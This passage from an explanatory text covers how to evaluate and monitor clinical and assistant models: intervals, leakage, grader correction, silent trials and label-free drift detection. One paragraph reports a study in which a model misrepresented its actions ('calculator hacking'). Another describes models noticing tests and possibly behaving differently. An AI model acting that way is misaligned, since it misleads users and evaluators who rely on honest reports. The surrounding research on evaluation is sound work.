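| Wilson (a corrected approximation) | 60% to 98% | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 59% to 98% | 72% to 99.8% |

The false certainty after a perfect score is more dangerous than an obviously wrong sensitivity of 109%, because good models often get a perfect score in a small test. A model that catches 95% of infections has a 60% chance of catching all ten, and the normal formula would then exclude the true value of 95%.

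Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true value. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal formula for large samples.) With 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases, also fell short with few cases. For example, if all ten answers are right, every resample scores 100%, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals were reliable even for small tests, while the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the distribution the method assumed, but with other distributions the method generally still did at least as well as the normal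 formula.

A Bayesian interval combines the test result with a prior, much as the clinic could combine its experts' opinion on mistyped values with checked records. If the prior is a $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ distribution and the model catches $s$ infected patients and misses $m$, the result is

$$\text{Beta}(a + s,\; b + m).$$

The uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which LiSA also starts from, acts like two extra patients, one caught and one missed.

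Suppose the clinic knows that a similar model caught 80% of infections at another hospital, and counts that result as 20 infected patients, 16 of them caught. If its own model then catches nine of ten infections, the interval runs from 68% to 94%. This is much narrower than before only because the clinic has assumed that the other model and its patients are comparable. If it counted the same result as 200 patients, the interval would run from about 73% to 84% even if its own model caught only six of ten. The clinic should therefore also report the interval with a uniform prior, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from its own test.

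Comparing two models takes even more data. If one version catches nine of the ten infected patients and another catches seven, a simple Bayesian comparison with uniform priors gives the first version an 84% chance of being more sensitive, so a clinic that installed it would have about a one in six chance of picking the less sensitive version.

All these intervals assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose the assistant's 100 test messages are ten original messages in ten versions each. If all versions of a message pass or fail together, the test is only as informative as one with ten messages, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% instead of 3%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with such groups, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable intervals at every size.

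### Cross-validation and leakage

Cross-validation would let the clinic test on all 600 patients. The developers would divide the patients into ten parts, called folds, train a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. If the ten models together catch 54 of the 60 infected patients, the measured sensitivity is again 90%, but the exact interval now runs from about 80% to 96%.

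That interval can be too narrow. Any two of the ten models share eight ninths of their training patients, so a few unusual records that cause errors in one model will probably cause errors in most of the others. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the 60 results as independent. The result also depends on how the patients are divided into folds. Developers can average over many divisions, but the average still depends on which 60 infected patients happen to be in the data. Also, the clinic would probably install an eleventh model, trained on all 600 patients, which nobody has tested.

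Random folds also mix earlier and later patients, although the model will only be used on future ones. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021), a study of a hospital infection model, split the training records by year instead, so each test used a year the model had not been trained on.

Cross-validation, like any other test, gives results that are too good if there is leakage. Leakage means that the model's training uses information from the test cases, or information that won't exist yet when the model makes its prediction. The clinic's developers could easily cause it by accident. A patient who came twice might be in both the training and the test set. Or, if the developers balanced the data by copying every infected record five times before dividing it, nearly every infected test patient would have a copy in the training set.

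Using the test patients to choose inputs is a less obvious mistake. Suppose the clinic has 200 yes-or-no inputs that are unrelated to infection, each "yes" for half of all patients. There is an 88% chance that at least one of them is "yes" for nine or more of the ten infected test patients. A developer who searched them for the best input would probably find one that seems to catch at least 90% of infections, though it would also flag half of the healthy patients.

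*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews that found leakage and related flaws in published studies. The reviewers found problems in all 62 radiology papers they examined, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and 11 of 58 in software engineering. These figures show that the mistakes often get past peer review, but they can't give an overall rate because reviewers may be more likely to examine fields where they suspect trouble. To avoid these mistakes, the clinic's developers should divide the data by patient before doing anything else. In cross-validation, they should repeat every step that uses the data, including the choice of inputs, within each training set.

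### Correcting an automatic grader

The clinic can collect plenty of answers from its assistant, but its staff have time to judge only a few of them. Another language model could grade thousands of answers cheaply, though it would make mistakes of its own. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that combines the two. Staff label a small random sample that the automatic grader has also judged, and the difference between their verdicts corrects the grader's result for all the other answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

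$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(Z_j - \lambda g_j\right).$$

Here $Z_j$ is 1 if staff consider answer $j$ faulty and 0 if they don't, and $g_j$ is the grader's verdict in the same form. $L$ is the number of answers with a staff label, $U$ is the number without one, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the grader gets.

Suppose staff find 20 faulty answers in a sample of 100. The grader flags 26 answers in the same sample, 18 of the faulty ones and 8 others. It also flags 24% of 2,000 further answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated share of faulty answers is

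$$24\% + (20\% - 26\%) = 18\%.$$

The margin of error is ±6.4 percentage points, compared with ±7.8 for the staff labels alone. The best value of $\lambda$ here is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 18.7% and a margin of ±5.5 points. To get the same precision without the grader, staff would have to label about 200 answers.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a test. If the grader's verdicts explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in the true labels, the number of labels needed falls by about that share. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.53, so the clinic would need roughly half as many labels.

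For any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value. If no good grader exists yet, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives a variant that trains one on the labelled cases themselves. This gives more precise results than setting aside some of the labels just for training.

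The method is much less useful for rare failures. If 0.5% of answers break the clinic's privacy policy, a random sample of 100 contains no violations 61% of the time. In those cases, the correction can't account for violations that the grader overlooks. The sample also has to be random, because checking only flagged answers would hide the grader's misses, as it would with a two-stage guardrail.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

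Even an accurate count of known failures doesn't tell the clinic how likely it is to meet a new kind. The kinds that have occurred exactly once provide a clue. Suppose staff test the assistant with 200 messages and find 12 failures of seven kinds. Four kinds occur once, one occurs twice and two occur three times. Now imagine removing one of the 200 tests and asking whether its result would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199. It would be new only if it showed one of the four kinds that occur once. The chance that the next message reveals a new kind of failure is therefore about

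$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{4}{200} = 2\%,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ the number of tests. This is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which biologists use to estimate how many animals belong to undiscovered species.

The estimate depends on how staff sort the failures. If telling a patient's sister and telling a neighbour each occurred once, and staff count them as one kind of failure, only two kinds remain that occurred once and the estimate falls to 1%. The estimate is also uncertain, but the clinic could be 95% confident that the chance of a new kind is below 1% if it ran 299 more tests, a number fixed in advance, and found no new kind among them.

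Developers often check test results as they come in and stop when these seem good enough. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid however often developers check it. They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. They drew sessions at random and stopped when the upper limit fell below 10%. Two versions of the method are meant to reduce labelling. One uses prediction-powered inference, and the other asks for a true label mainly when the automatic grader is uncertain.

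| Method | True labels needed (average) | Sessions needed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| True label for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 896 | 8,943 |
| Labels mainly for uncertain cases | 3,297 | 6,291 |

Prediction-powered inference saved 2,149 labels but required 5,898 more sessions, so it is worthwhile only if a label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as running a session. Requesting labels mainly for uncertain cases saved nothing in this setting. A language model produced the "true" labels. The experiment shows how the method performs if those labels are right, but not how accurate they were.

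A 10% limit is also quite loose here, because only about 15% of the sessions contained a failure. When testing stopped, up to two thirds of future failures could still have been of kinds nobody had seen. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that their method does not account for how harmful a failure is. For the clinic, one unseen failure that sends a patient home untreated could matter more than dozens of badly worded answers. The method also needs test messages that resemble those from real patients, or a known correction for the difference.

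### Simulated and synthetic test cases

Developers can get realistic test messages by reusing old ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, without identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. A language model checks these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast for the rate after release.

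Forecasts for three releases correlated strongly with the rates that the same grader later measured in real use (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But a high correlation is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average error was no lower. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most to a developer who wants to know what a new model will do differently.

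The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product, not from outdated conversations. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even then, any kind of failure that the grader can't detect would be missing from both the forecast and the measured rate.

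Real conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, and noticing might change its behaviour. A detector classed at least 98.9% of the trajectories from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real traffic. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on this and two other measures of test awareness.

The clinic's assistant is new, so it has no past conversations, but patients have probably sent similar messages to the staff. The clinic could also use public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. WildChat would be less useful to the clinic because few of its users probably asked for a relative's test results.

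An assistant that can look up or change records must not touch the live database during a test, so the clinic would have to simulate the database too. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of software tools. When another model was shown a real session and a simulated one, it at first picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

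None of this helps much with very rare failures. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

The infection model's developers could generate artificial patients from the 60 infected records. If the model detected infection in 900 of 1,000 such patients, the exact interval would run from 88% to 92%, but it would apply only to artificial patients, whose records would still be based on just 60 real ones. Artificial cases are more useful for specific questions. For example, the developers could lower the temperature in every infected patient's record to see how many infections the model would miss if a strain caused no fever. This would show how much the model relies on fever, but not how likely such a strain is.

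### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people who make decisions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for it. At the clinic it could work like this:

1. The developers fix the model, the alert threshold and the result that would count as a pass.
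2. They connect the model to the clinic's live data. For each patient, the software stores the inputs, the risk estimate and the time at which it was ready.
3. Nurses and doctors treat patients as before, without seeing the estimates.
4. When the outcomes arrive 30 days later, the developers compare them with the stored estimates. They also check how often inputs were missing or late and how many patients fell outside the model's operating range.

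The trial would take about five months to cover the 82 infected patients from the earlier calculation, including a final month of waiting for outcomes. Nobody acts on the estimates during the trial, so they can't influence the outcomes. Once the model is in use, a flagged patient may get antibiotics so early that no test ever confirms the infection, which makes a correct alert look false.

A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on stored data would miss. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models in hospitals, gives the example of developers who selected their patients using information that becomes available only after the prediction. If they had excluded everyone who later moved to another hospital, for instance, their test results would describe a group of patients that nobody can identify on arrival.

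*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidney images from 150 patients, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

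The new patients were younger, and the affected side differed more often from the training data. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones PNG files. After they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They had found this fix using the trial's own data, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91 to 0.92. The updated model caught at least 97% of the obstructed kidneys but also flagged nearly half of the others. The 75 images of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children, so these results are less certain than they would be if each image came from a different child.

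The hospital model that Ötles and colleagues tested at the University of Michigan held up much better. It predicts infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. In a year-long silent trial covering 26,864 hospital stays and 188 infections, its AUC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored data from the year before.

To find out what caused the difference, the researchers later extracted the trial year's records again from the research database. On these cleaned-up records, the model had an AUC of 0.783. This splits the gap into two parts:

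$$\underbrace{0.778 - 0.767}_{\text{total: } 0.011} = \underbrace{(0.778 - 0.783)}_{\text{change of year: } -0.005} + \underbrace{(0.783 - 0.767)}_{\text{live data: } 0.016}.$$

The live data seems to have caused the whole loss in AUC. When the researchers replaced the live medication histories with the cleaned-up ones for the first half of the trial, the AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. But the total gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.033 to 0.056, so even 188 infections were too few to show that the AUC had fallen at all. The risk estimates themselves clearly became less accurate, mostly because of the change of year. The software also failed to run on 10 of 356 days, which no test on stored data would have revealed.

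The results from these two hospitals can't show how often silent trials uncover serious problems, and researchers may be more likely to publish a trial with an instructive result. There is also no standard way to run a silent trial. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that terms and reporting vary widely and that no formal guidance exists. McCradden and colleagues have started an international group to write guidance.

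Even a well-run silent trial can't show whether the model helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart drugs, leaves several questions to later studies in which clinicians see the outputs. These include whether clinicians trust the model too much, how often they overrule it and how it affects their work.

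The clinic's trial would at least put an upper limit on the benefit from alerts. Suppose the model flags four of the five infected patients each week, and the stored records show that nurses recognised three of those four without it. The alerts can then help at most one patient a week. If nurses act on only 60% of the alerts for patients they would have missed, the alerts help about one patient every 12 days. And if nurses become less careful with patients the model doesn't flag, they may miss the fifth patient, whom they might otherwise have recognised.

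Measuring the overall effect requires comparing patients treated with and without the model's estimates, ideally in a randomised trial, as *AI as an intervention* recommends. If the model reduced the share of infections that the clinic misses from 40% to 20%, a trial would need about 82 infected patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. The clinic would need about eight months to see that many.

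## Monitoring when outcomes are unknown

Until a patient's outcome arrives, the clinic can judge the model's answer only from the patient's inputs and the estimate itself.

Monitors that need no labels use this information in three ways. Drift tests compare recent patients with past ones. Accuracy estimators use the model's confidence to estimate how many of its answers are probably right. Disagreement methods look for other models that fit the past data equally well and check whether they give different answers for the new patients. All three methods apply to groups of patients, while an abstention score applies to one patient at a time.

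### Tests for drift

Drift is the usual word for a distribution shift that appears while a model is in use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks for drift in one input. If $F(t)$ is the share of patients whose value is at most $t$, the test measures the largest gap between past and new patients:

$$D = \max_t \left| F_{\text{past}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t) \right|.$$

With $n$ past and $m$ new patients, the gap $D$ is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$. The test doesn't use labels, so the clinic can use all 600 past patients as its reference sample. With 50 new patients in a week, the limit is 0.20. If 60% of past patients but only 35% of this week's had a temperature of at most 37.5 °C, $D$ would be at least 0.25 and the monitor would raise an alarm.

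The test would usually detect the change caused by the care home, which raises the share of patients over 80 from 10% to 40%. It would probably miss the strain that causes little fever. Only one patient in ten is infected, so $F$ would move by at most 0.10 even if every infected patient's temperature became normal. The clinic would have to pool about 270 new patients for a gap of 0.10 to be significant. That would take more than five weeks, and the first outcomes would have arrived by then.

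*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same dependence on sample size in two monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. When the researchers switched from one collection of aerial images to another, both tools generally detected the change more often as the number of images per test grew.

Testing many inputs creates another problem. Suppose the clinic records 30 values per patient and tests each of them every week at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

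$$1 - 0.95^{30} = 0.79.$$

The clinic would have a false alarm in 79% of weeks. Inputs such as temperature and pulse tend to rise together, which usually lowers this figure, but staff would still soon learn to ignore the monitor. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each test must be significant at the 0.17% level. This keeps the weekly false alarm rate at or below 5% even if the inputs are related, but it raises the limit for $D$ from 0.20 to 0.28. The clinic would still have up to two or three false alarms a year.

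Testing each input separately also misses changes in how the inputs relate to each other. For example, a software fault might attach each patient's C-reactive protein result to the next patient's record. The distribution of results would not change, so no KS test would detect the fault, even though the model would be working from scrambled records.

A multivariate test can catch this because it looks at all the inputs together. In the classifier two-sample test, developers train a second model to tell past patients from new ones. The clinic's developers could take 50 of each, train the model on half and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the second model can only guess, and it will be right for 32 or more of the 50 test patients only about 3% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of drift. This replaces 30 tests with one, but half of the week's patients go into training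 the second model, and 25 may be too few for it to learn a subtle pattern.

Black-box shift detection is another way to reduce the number of tests. It applies the KS test to the deployed model's outputs instead of its inputs, so it ignores changes that don't affect the outputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports that, in earlier work, this method reliably detected several artificial changes to images with about 200 cases. The clinic sees that many patients in four weeks.

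An alarm from any of these tests shows that something has changed, but not that the model has become worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that the shifts they detect may not affect performance. In Lee's supply-chain study, such tests flagged both harmless and disastrous shifts, so the clinic also needs a way to estimate how much harm a shift does.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

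If a model's confidence is realistic, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. For example, when the clinic's model averages 90% confidence across 50 patients, about 45 of its answers should be right. Operators need this estimate after the data shifts, but confidence is often less realistic then. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that average confidence can exceed the true accuracy after such a shift, which makes the estimate too optimistic.

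Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses a score $s(x)$, such as the probability of the most likely class, and works in two steps:

1. On $n$ labelled cases, the developers find a threshold $t$ such that the share of cases scoring below it equals the error rate:

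$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) < t] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i].$$

2. On $m$ new cases without labels, the share scoring below the same threshold is the estimated error rate:

$$\widehat{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[s(x'_j) < t].$$

The clinic's model made 12 errors on the 100 calibration patients. If its confidence was below 72% for 12 of the 100, the threshold is 72%. These need not be the 12 patients it got wrong, because only the counts have to match. If the model's confidence is below 72% for nine of this week's 50 patients, the estimated error rate is 18%.

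The method assumes that the threshold that gives the right error rate on old patients will also give the right rate on new ones. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold could differ after a shift, but keeping the old threshold worked well in their experiments on image and text datasets. ATC's estimates there were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, *Label-Free Performance Estimation* notes that ATC can be substantially biased if the shift changes how confidence relates to errors.

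The clinic's estimate would also be noisy. With a true error rate of 12%, nine or more of 50 patients would fall below the threshold in about one week in seven. The 12% is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 100 patients.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare disease. A model that never flagged anyone would be right for 90% of the clinic's patients. If the risk estimates $\hat{p}_i$ are realistic, the clinic can estimate sensitivity instead, by dividing the expected number of infections among flagged patients by the expected number among all patients:

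$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} \hat{p}_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} \hat{p}_i}.$$

Suppose the eight flagged patients have predicted risks that add up to 4, and the other 42 have predicted risks that add up to 1. The estimated sensitivity is $4/5 = 80\%$. But this depends heavily on the estimates for the unflagged patients, which average 2.4%. If their true average risk is 5%, the expected number of infections among them is 2.1 instead of 1, and the sensitivity is 66%.

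This is a particular danger when developers correct all confidences by the same rule. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. A single correction can make the average right while widening the gap between the classes. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several confidence scores. In tests on natural and medical images across 6,572 settings, it reduced the estimation error for real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with the best earlier methods. The tests concentrated on changes in how the images were taken, such as a different scanner, so they provide little evidence of how MOVAL would perform on a new strain. The clinic would also have only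 the ten infected patients in its calibration set to fit the correction for that class.

Some methods turn such estimates into a decision. The *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether a model's estimated accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is within a chosen margin of its accuracy on the test set. Because this check uses estimated accuracy, a model can pass even when its true accuracy is far lower. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict which answers are wrong. The second model only has to rank cases roughly by error, which is easier than predicting the size of each error. But according to the paper, nobody can be sure without labels that the method's alarm still works after a shift. At the clinic, the second model would have only 12 errors to learn from.

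*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) gives an example of a failed estimate. The researchers trained a model on 4,000 cases from the messaging service Telegram in January and followed it until May without retraining. One of their monitors estimated the error rate as the average of one minus the model's confidence.

| Month | Error rate implied by confidence | True error rate |
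|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The true error rate more than doubled, while the rate implied by the monitor rose by three percentage points and stopped rising after March. An operator who watched only this monitor would have missed that errors were still increasing in spring. On data from Reddit, the true error rate rose from 15% to 35% over four years, while the implied rate rose from 24% to 27%. The paper reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.90 between the monitor and the true error, but each is based on only five periods and ignores the size of the changes.

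### Detectron

Disagreement methods use underspecification. Suppose one version of the clinic's model relies on fever and another on blood values. If they agree on this week's patients, the choice between them hardly matters. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the clinic can't tell which from the past data.

Comparing a few ordinary models might miss such a disagreement, so Ginsberg and colleagues search for it. Their method, Detectron, trains new models to agree with the past data and to contradict the deployed model on the new cases wherever they can. Let $f$ be the deployed model, $g$ a new model, $P$ the labelled training cases and $Q$ the unlabelled new ones. Training minimises

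$$\sum_{P} \ell\big(g(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{Q} \tilde{\ell}\big(g(x), f(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{|Q| + 1}.$$

The first penalty, $\ell$, is the usual one for wrong answers. The second, $\tilde{\ell}$, is high when $g$ agrees with $f$. With two classes, this means training on the new patients with the deployed model's answers reversed. The small weight $\lambda$ keeps the new model from performing worse on past patients in order to contradict $f$. With 20 new patients, $\lambda$ is 1/21, so contradicting $f$ on all 20 counts for slightly less than getting one more training patient right. Training also stops early if performance on held-out past cases falls by more than 5%.

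Detectron trains up to five such models in turn, each concentrating on the new cases where no earlier one has contradicted $f$. The disagreement rate is the share of new cases on which at least one of these models contradicts $f$. To find the normal rate, the developers repeat the procedure 100 times on equally large samples of familiar cases that the deployed model has not seen. Suppose the new models contradict $f$ on at most 6 of 20 familiar patients in 95 of the 100 rounds. If they contradict it on 11 of this week's 20 patients, the monitor raises an alarm. Another version uses a KS test to compare the combined models' uncertainty, measured as entropy, on new and familiar cases.

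The clinic could quickly retrain a small model hundreds of times, but its limited supply of familiar patients would be an obstacle. Ginsberg and colleagues assume far more familiar cases than new ones. If the clinic drew its samples of 20 from the 100 calibration patients, the same people would appear repeatedly, and the normal range would depend on who happened to be among those 100.

*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on Detectron because Detectron needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 samples. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in Detectron's training penalty. Standard training can't maximise the number of disagreements directly, so Detectron uses a smooth substitute. Marchant and colleagues proved that even perfectly optimising this substitute with unlimited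 data can fail to produce the greatest possible disagreement. Their replacement penalty doesn't have this problem, and it raised the detection rate for harmful shifts in their experiments.

### D3M

A hospital that uses Detectron has to keep the training data available and train new models every time it checks for a shift. Privacy rules may forbid the first, and a small device may not be able to do the second. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, avoid both with a method called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). It has three steps:

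1. **Train.** The developers train a network with a Bayesian last layer. For each case, this layer gives a probability distribution over possible class scores instead of one fixed set of scores. The model's answer, $\bar{y}$, is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a random sample of $m$ held-out familiar cases. The software draws scores for every case, converts them into probabilities and picks a class $\hat{y}$ at random according to these. It does this $K = 5{,}000$ times and records the highest disagreement with the model's own answers:

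$$\phi = \max_{k \leq K} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\big].$$

   Repeating this for 1,000 samples gives 1,000 values of $\phi$, which form the normal range.

3. **Deploy.** The monitor collects $m$ new cases, calculates $\phi$ in the same way and raises an alarm if it is at or above the 90th percentile of the normal range. When nothing has changed, this should give a false alarm rate of about 10%.

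For example, the highest disagreement might be below 24% in nine out of ten samples of 50 familiar patients. If the highest disagreement reached 30% for this week's 50 patients, the monitor would raise an alarm.

Temperature controls how much the randomly drawn answers vary. At a temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their patient records, the chance that a drawn answer differs from the model's answer equals one minus the model's confidence in its own answer. $\phi$ therefore depends mainly on average confidence, and D3M shares a weakness with the confidence-based estimators. If the model is confidently wrong about the new patients, the drawn answers will mostly agree with it.

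### Detection with 10, 20 and 50 cases

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on three shifts known to make models perform worse. In the first, a heart-disease model was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The second used CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10 on which many models do slightly worse than on the original. The third used Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images, with new images from a different hospital. The table gives detection rates for 10, 20 and 50 unlabelled cases. The row for Detectron with entropy comes from Ginsberg and colleagues' paper, because Nguyen and colleagues did not include that method.

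| Method | Heart disease (10 / 20 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 20 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 20 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.15 / 0.51 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Ordinary ensemble (entropy) | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
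| Detectron (entropy) | 0.45 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |

With ten images from Camelyon17, Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, D3M 89% and black-box shift detection 16%. On the heart-disease data, which most resemble the clinic's, D3M detected 38% of shifts with ten patients and 25% with 20. The drop from 38% to 25% is probably noise, because results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 and 28 percentage points. With 50 patients, the average detection rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. A clinic trains its monitor once, so it might get one that nearly always works or one that seldom does, and it couldn't easily tell which. With 200 patients, the detection rate reached 99% and varied little.

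The comparison also favours D3M because it was allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, whereas the figures for the other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues counted only training runs whose false alarm rate on familiar data stayed below 10%. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts, which a clinic couldn't do before it had met a harmful shift. The table therefore supports the claim that disagreement methods need fewer cases than most drift tests, but not the claim that D3M matches Detectron. D3M's main advantage is that it needs no training data or retraining once it is in use.

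Even a good detection rate can leave most alarms false. Suppose a harmful shift is present in one week out of 50, and the clinic uses D3M with 50 patients a week. It detects the shift 69% of the time and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other weeks. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.69}{0.02 \times 0.69 + 0.98 \times 0.10} = 12\%.$$

### Harmless and harmful change in hospital data

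Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records from the GEMINI collection, covering more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model used about 900 inputs to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, and the monitor examined 200 patients at a time.

The first test trained the model on older records and then evaluated it on patients from each half-year up to the end of 2021. The inputs clearly changed over that period, but the model's performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, whereas tests that measure the distance between old and new inputs often flagged the changes.

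In the second test, the researchers created a harmful shift. They trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days, and added growing numbers of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. As the share of older patients rose, the model's performance fell and D3M detected the change more often.

The other methods also detected this second shift, so D3M's results stand out only in the first test, where it raised no alarm. The age test was rather easy, because checking ages against a declared operating range of 18 to 52 would have flagged every patient over 85 without any statistics. A harder test would mix harmless changes like those in the first test with a harmful change in which each patient looked ordinary.

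Nguyen and colleagues also prove only that an idealised version of D3M detects a harmful shift if it has enough cases and the alternative models can disagree more on the new data than on familiar data. If the models can't disagree more on the new data, the detection rate can be about as low as the false alarm rate, however many new cases arrive. They recommend training a more accurate model, because fewer alternatives can then match it. This is hard with 40 infected training patients. Many different models would fit those patients about equally well and would already disagree about familiar patients, so a new disagreement might not stand out.

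### Two worlds with the same inputs

All these proofs assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If that relation changes but the inputs don't, no method can detect the change without labels. Two possible worlds show why. In both, ten of the clinic's 50 weekly patients have a fever, and the model flags exactly those ten.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
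| Infected patients among them | 4 | 1 |
| Patients without fever, none flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Infected patients among them | 1 | 4 |
| Share of infections caught | 80% | 20% |
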